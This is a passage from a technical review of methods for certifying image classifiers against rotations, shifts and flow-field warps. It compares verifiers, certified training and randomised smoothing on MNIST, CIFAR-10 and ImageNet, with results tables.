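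The benefit is largest when the verifier has to handle the whole range at once. For a small convolutional network, PWL certified 48% of 50 MNIST images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, while single lines with the same solver certified 20%. For one range of shifts, PWL certified 32% and single lines certified none.

The table compares the methods on 100 MNIST images with rotations of up to 30 degrees. The times come from different computers.

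| Method | Width of each interval | Images certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86 | 48 |
| Single lines with the more exact solver | 6° | 89 | 38 |
| PWL | 6° | 91 | 28 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98 | 211 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0.4 |

Tighter bounds and a better solver together certified five more images than DeepG, but narrower intervals certified twelve more. Narrowing the intervals also helps more than shrinking the margin. Cohen and colleagues found that dividing each interval into 25,000 parts instead of 250 made little difference.

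However, the number of intervals multiplies when a warp has several parameters. Rotations of up to 30 degrees either way need 60 intervals of 1 degree. Horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 3 pixels either way need 30 intervals each, if they are divided into the 0.2-pixel steps that Cohen and colleagues used for shifts of up to 1 pixel. Covering every combination then takes 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 separate proofs for each image. Engstrom and colleagues attacked this range of warps on CIFAR-10, but none of the deterministic results in this section covers it.

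Batten and colleagues' results also show why an image that fails certification isn't necessarily vulnerable. For small shears on a simpler network, their solver certified 20% of images using single-line bounds and found apparent counterexamples for the other 80%. With PWL bounds, it certified 26%. If both tests used the same 50 images, at least three of the counterexamples were images that the looser single-line bounds allowed but no real shear could produce.

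### Training a network for certification

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, used much looser bounds that need very little computation. Their verifier, FGV, gives each pixel only a lower and an upper bound on its brightness over an interval of warps. The weights that interpolation gives to the original pixels depend on the warp and the image size but not on the image's content, so FGV calculates them once and reuses them for every image. It also skips weights of zero, which typically make up more than 99% of the total.

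FGV makes up for its loose bounds by using extremely narrow intervals. In one of Cohen and colleagues' tests, each interval was 0.0002 degrees wide, so covering rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction took 100,000 intervals.

Because FGV is so fast, Yang and colleagues could also use it during training. Each step of their method, certified geometric training, picks a random angle θ and a narrow interval around it, from θ − ν to θ + ν. It then minimises

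κ · L(f(x_θ), y) + (1 − κ) · L(f̂(x_[θ−ν, θ+ν]), y)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the image rotated by θ. In the second term, f̂ combines the lowest score that the bounds allow for the correct class with the highest scores they allow for the other classes. The number κ sets the balance between accuracy and provable robustness. Because each step uses a new angle, training gradually covers the whole range without processing every interval at every step.

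The next table compares this approach with DeepG for networks trained on warped images with added pixel noise. All figures are percentages. DeepG's certified figures come from 100 images, and FGV's come from 10,000.

| Warps | Noise-and-warp training, clean | DeepG, certified | Certified training, clean | FGV, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1 | 86.0 | 99.1 | 94.2 |
| MNIST, shifts ±2 pixels | 99.1 | 77.0 | 99.2 | 89.8 |
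| MNIST, rotation ±5°, scaling, contrast and brightness | 99.3 | 34.0 | 99.1 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 71.2 | 65.0 | 80.5 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | 68.5 | 39.0 | 70.1 | 51.0 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that training a network to be easy to certify, then using a fast but loose verifier, works better than using a precise verifier on a normally trained network. Later results for single rotations no longer support this. DeepG's 86% on MNIST came from 6-degree intervals, and the same network reaches 98% with 1-degree intervals. On CIFAR-10, the two approaches certify the same 65% of DeepG's 100 images, although the network with certified training has higher clean accuracy.

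On TinyImageNet, a small network with certified training had 26% clean accuracy and 13% certified accuracy for rotations of up to 5 degrees. A larger one had 32% clean and 17% certified accuracy. The network that Cohen and colleagues tested had no special training against warps, but it had 59% clean and 18% certified accuracy on their 100 images. Certified training may still be the better choice for warps with several parameters, where the number of narrow intervals grows quickly. Its largest gain in the table, from 34% to 92.6%, was for a combination of four warps.

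FGV works poorly on networks that haven't trained with it. On DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, it certified at most 23% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with Super-DeepG's 65%. Intervals ten times narrower still, which took 443 seconds per image, did not raise this figure. This is surprising, since such narrow intervals should leave almost no slack. Rounding errors may have become larger than the intervals themselves.

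Certified training made a bigger difference in a test on driving. Yang and colleagues trained networks to predict a car's steering angle from a camera image, and bounded the prediction for rotations of up to 2 degrees. For a network without certified training, the bounds covered the full range from −90 to 90 degrees, so the proof was useless. With certified training, the bounds were 5.4 degrees wide on average. The error on unaltered images also averaged 5.4 degrees, and the guaranteed limit on the error under rotation averaged 8.1 degrees. Ordinary training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to reduce memorisation, gave a slightly lower error of 4.9 degrees but no useful guarantee.

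### Smoothing over random rotations

Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many random versions of an image. It is similar to the voting defence of Engstrom and colleagues, but draws the warps from a specific distribution so that a theorem can guarantee the result.

To smooth over rotations, the system rotates the input by random angles from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It then returns the label that the network gives most often. Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability of the most common label and p_B an upper limit on the probability of any other. If rotations combined perfectly, the label would stay the same for every rotation smaller than

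r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 30 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 15 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 38 degrees. Rotating the input by 10 degrees moves the whole distribution of angles by 10 degrees, but the old and new distributions still overlap a great deal, so the votes can't change completely.

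The theorem requires that rotating an image by 15 degrees and then by another 15 gives exactly the same result as rotating it by 30 degrees. Digital images don't meet this condition, because each rotation interpolates between pixels and blurs the image slightly. The system's random rotations of an attacked image therefore differ slightly from rotations of the original, and the theorem doesn't apply.

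To solve this, Fischer and colleagues calculate a number E that the interpolation error, measured as the Euclidean distance between the twice-rotated and once-rotated images, will very rarely exceed. They then make the network's answer for each rotated image stable against any pixel change of size E by taking a second vote over copies with random pixel noise. With 200 rotations and 15,000 noisy copies of each, the network runs 3 million times for one CIFAR-10 image. To reduce the error, they also blur the images and hide the edges, where rotation loses content.

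The table gives the percentage of test images certified for each range of rotations.

| Dataset | No rotation | ±10° | ±20° | ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 30 | 27 | 22 |
| ImageNet | 32 | 29 | 22 | 16 |

The ImageNet figures aren't full certificates, because calculating the largest interpolation error over all the attacker's rotations took too long for images of that size. Fischer and colleagues instead used the largest error among ten random rotations. They note that the result formally covers only an attacker who picks rotations at random. These figures replace the ones originally published, which were wrong because of a programming error.

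The CIFAR-10 scores are low mainly because the two votes reduce accuracy, as the system certifies only 35% even with no rotation. When Fischer and colleagues tuned the system for rotations of up to 10 degrees, it certified 37%, still far below the 65% that DeepG certified with a different network. They expect that making the underlying network more resistant to pixel noise would directly improve their results.

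They also tested smoothing over rotations without the correction for interpolation. This version provides no guarantee, but on CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy from 26% to 85% when the attacker chose the worst of 100 random rotations within 30 degrees. However, the attacker seems to have chosen the rotations that most harmed the unprotected network, not the whole defence, so 85% could be too high.

### Smoothing with pixel noise only

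Li and colleagues' TSS divides image changes into two kinds. A change is "resolvable" if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with a different setting. Whole-pixel shifts with mirrored borders, Gaussian blur and changes in brightness are all resolvable. For these, TSS smooths directly over the change.

Rotation and scaling aren't resolvable because of interpolation, so for these TSS adds random noise to the pixels rather than smoothing over the angle. It samples many angles in the range and calculates how large a pixel change the smoothed network can withstand at each one. It then uses the greatest rate at which the image can change with the angle to calculate an upper limit on the distance between any other rotated image in the range and the nearest sampled one. For example, if the network withstands any change of size 0.5 at every sampled angle, and no rotated image is more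 than 0.4 from a sampled one, then no rotation in the range succeeds.

TSS uses a margin similar to DeepG's, but it limits the change in the whole image and doesn't need bounds for each layer of the network. This lets TSS handle much larger networks. It certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Unlike Fischer and colleagues' 16%, this figure is based on a rigorous limit on the interpolation error, so it covers an attacker who picks the worst rotation.

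*GSmooth* (2022) describes both methods as limited to simple transformations that are easy to analyse mathematically, and extends smoothing to more complex ones.

### What the guarantees mean in practice

DeepG, Super-DeepG, PWL and FGV give deterministic guarantees, so a correctly calculated certificate is always true. Smoothing gives probabilistic guarantees, because it can only estimate how often the network returns each label. Fischer and colleagues use a confidence level of 99%, so the method can produce a false certificate up to 1% of the time, or for up to ten in 1,000 images on average. More random samples reduce this risk but require more computation.

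A deterministic certificate applies to the network itself, which classifies each new image in a single run, whereas a smoothing certificate applies only to the system that takes the vote. That system must repeat the vote for every image, which takes up to 10,000 runs according to Yang and colleagues. It may also decline to answer if the vote is too close.

Most certificates for rotations start from the original image and prove that its label won't change when an attacker rotates it. The certified accuracy on test images then estimates how often this will hold for new ones. The problem is harder for a user who receives a picture that someone may already have rotated, because the original is unknown. With pixel noise, the user can check all images within the noise budget of the received picture, and the original must be among them. But rotating a picture back doesn't exactly restore the original,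 again because of interpolation.

Fischer and colleagues work backwards from the received image to limits on the value of each pixel in the possible originals. They tested the method on MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees. The system labelled 82% correctly, and for 81% it certified that the label matched the original's. For shifts of up to 1 pixel, the figures were 75% and 59%.

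### Certificates for flow fields

A flow field can move each pixel differently, rather than moving them all according to a single angle, so it needs a different kind of bound. Ruoss and colleagues limit each displacement to δ and the difference between neighbouring displacements to γ. They first calculate the darkest and brightest values each pixel can take within distance δ. Between four neighbouring pixels, interpolated brightness always reaches its extremes on the boundary of the allowed area, so the program needs to check only a few points. For greyscale images, the resulting range is exact if every pixel can move independently.

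These ranges leave out smoothness. To include it, Ruoss and colleagues bound each pixel's brightness by a linear function of its displacement and add the limit γ on the difference between neighbouring displacements. They illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two neighbouring pixels, a and b, as input and labels the image correctly if b − a − 0.125 is above zero. Each pixel can move by up to 0.5 in each direction.

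With independent ranges, a can be as high as 0.25 and b as low as 0.25, so the lowest possible value is −0.125 and the proof fails. Now let v and w be the horizontal displacements of a and b. The linear bounds are a ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v and b ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w, which give

b − a − 0.125 ≥ 0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v

If v and w can each be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, the lowest value is still −0.125, so DeepG's approach of fitting linear bounds is not enough by itself. It works for rotations because all pixels depend on the same angle, but here each pixel has its own displacement. If a smoothness constraint requires v and w to differ by at most 0.25, the lowest value rises to 0.0625 and the proof succeeds.

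The table gives the percentage of images certified for two small networks, with a time limit of five minutes per image. The MNIST network was trained on pixel noise, and the CIFAR-10 network was trained to be provably robust to it.

| Largest displacement δ, in pixels | MNIST, no smoothness limit | MNIST, γ = 0.1 | MNIST, γ = 0.001 | CIFAR-10, no smoothness limit | CIFAR-10, γ = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, γ = 0.001 |
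|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 98 | 98 | 56 | 60 | 73 |
| 0.4 | 89 | 91 | 99 | 42 | 51 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 76 | 85 | 89 | 34 | 42 | 48 |

These figures are probably shares of the images that the network labelled correctly, not certified accuracies. Ruoss and colleagues also report certifying 89% of images for a larger CIFAR-10 network with provable training, but the clean accuracy of such networks is usually well below 89%.

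The results for γ = 0.001 cover only warps that barely bend the image. Opposite corners of a 28-by-28-pixel image are 54 steps apart, counting from neighbour to neighbour, so their displacements can differ by at most 0.054 pixels in each direction. Such a warp is almost the same as shifting the whole image by up to half a pixel. The columns with no smoothness limit are the most relevant to the capped stAdv, which penalises roughness but doesn't limit it. But Jordan and colleagues' cap is 1.6 pixels on CIFAR-10, more than three times the largest displacement in the table. On MNIST, the share of images certified for another network without a smoothness limit fell from 91% at 0.3 pixels to 5% at 0.9 pixels.

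Rotating an MNIST image by 1 degree moves each pixel by at most about 0.24 pixels in each direction, and neighbouring displacements differ by less than 0.02. Apart from pixels whose source point falls outside the image, this fits within the limits δ = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, though not γ = 0.001. Ruoss and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about very small angles when they write that even small rotations need values of δ and γ that are out of reach, and recommend specialised methods for them. But a 5-degree rotation moves some pixels by more than 1.2 pixels, well beyond any displacement in the table.

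Flow fields are harder to certify than rotations mainly because the verifier can't divide the range into small intervals. Each added parameter multiplies the number of intervals, and a CIFAR-10 flow field has 2,048 parameters. The verifier must therefore handle all the allowed flow fields at once, with only weak constraints linking neighbouring pixels to rule out images that no smooth warp could produce. These constraints also add a lot of computation. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, with a maximum displacement of 0.4 pixels, including a smoothness limit of 0.1 raised the certified share from 87% to 89% and the average time per image from about 7 minutes to 19.
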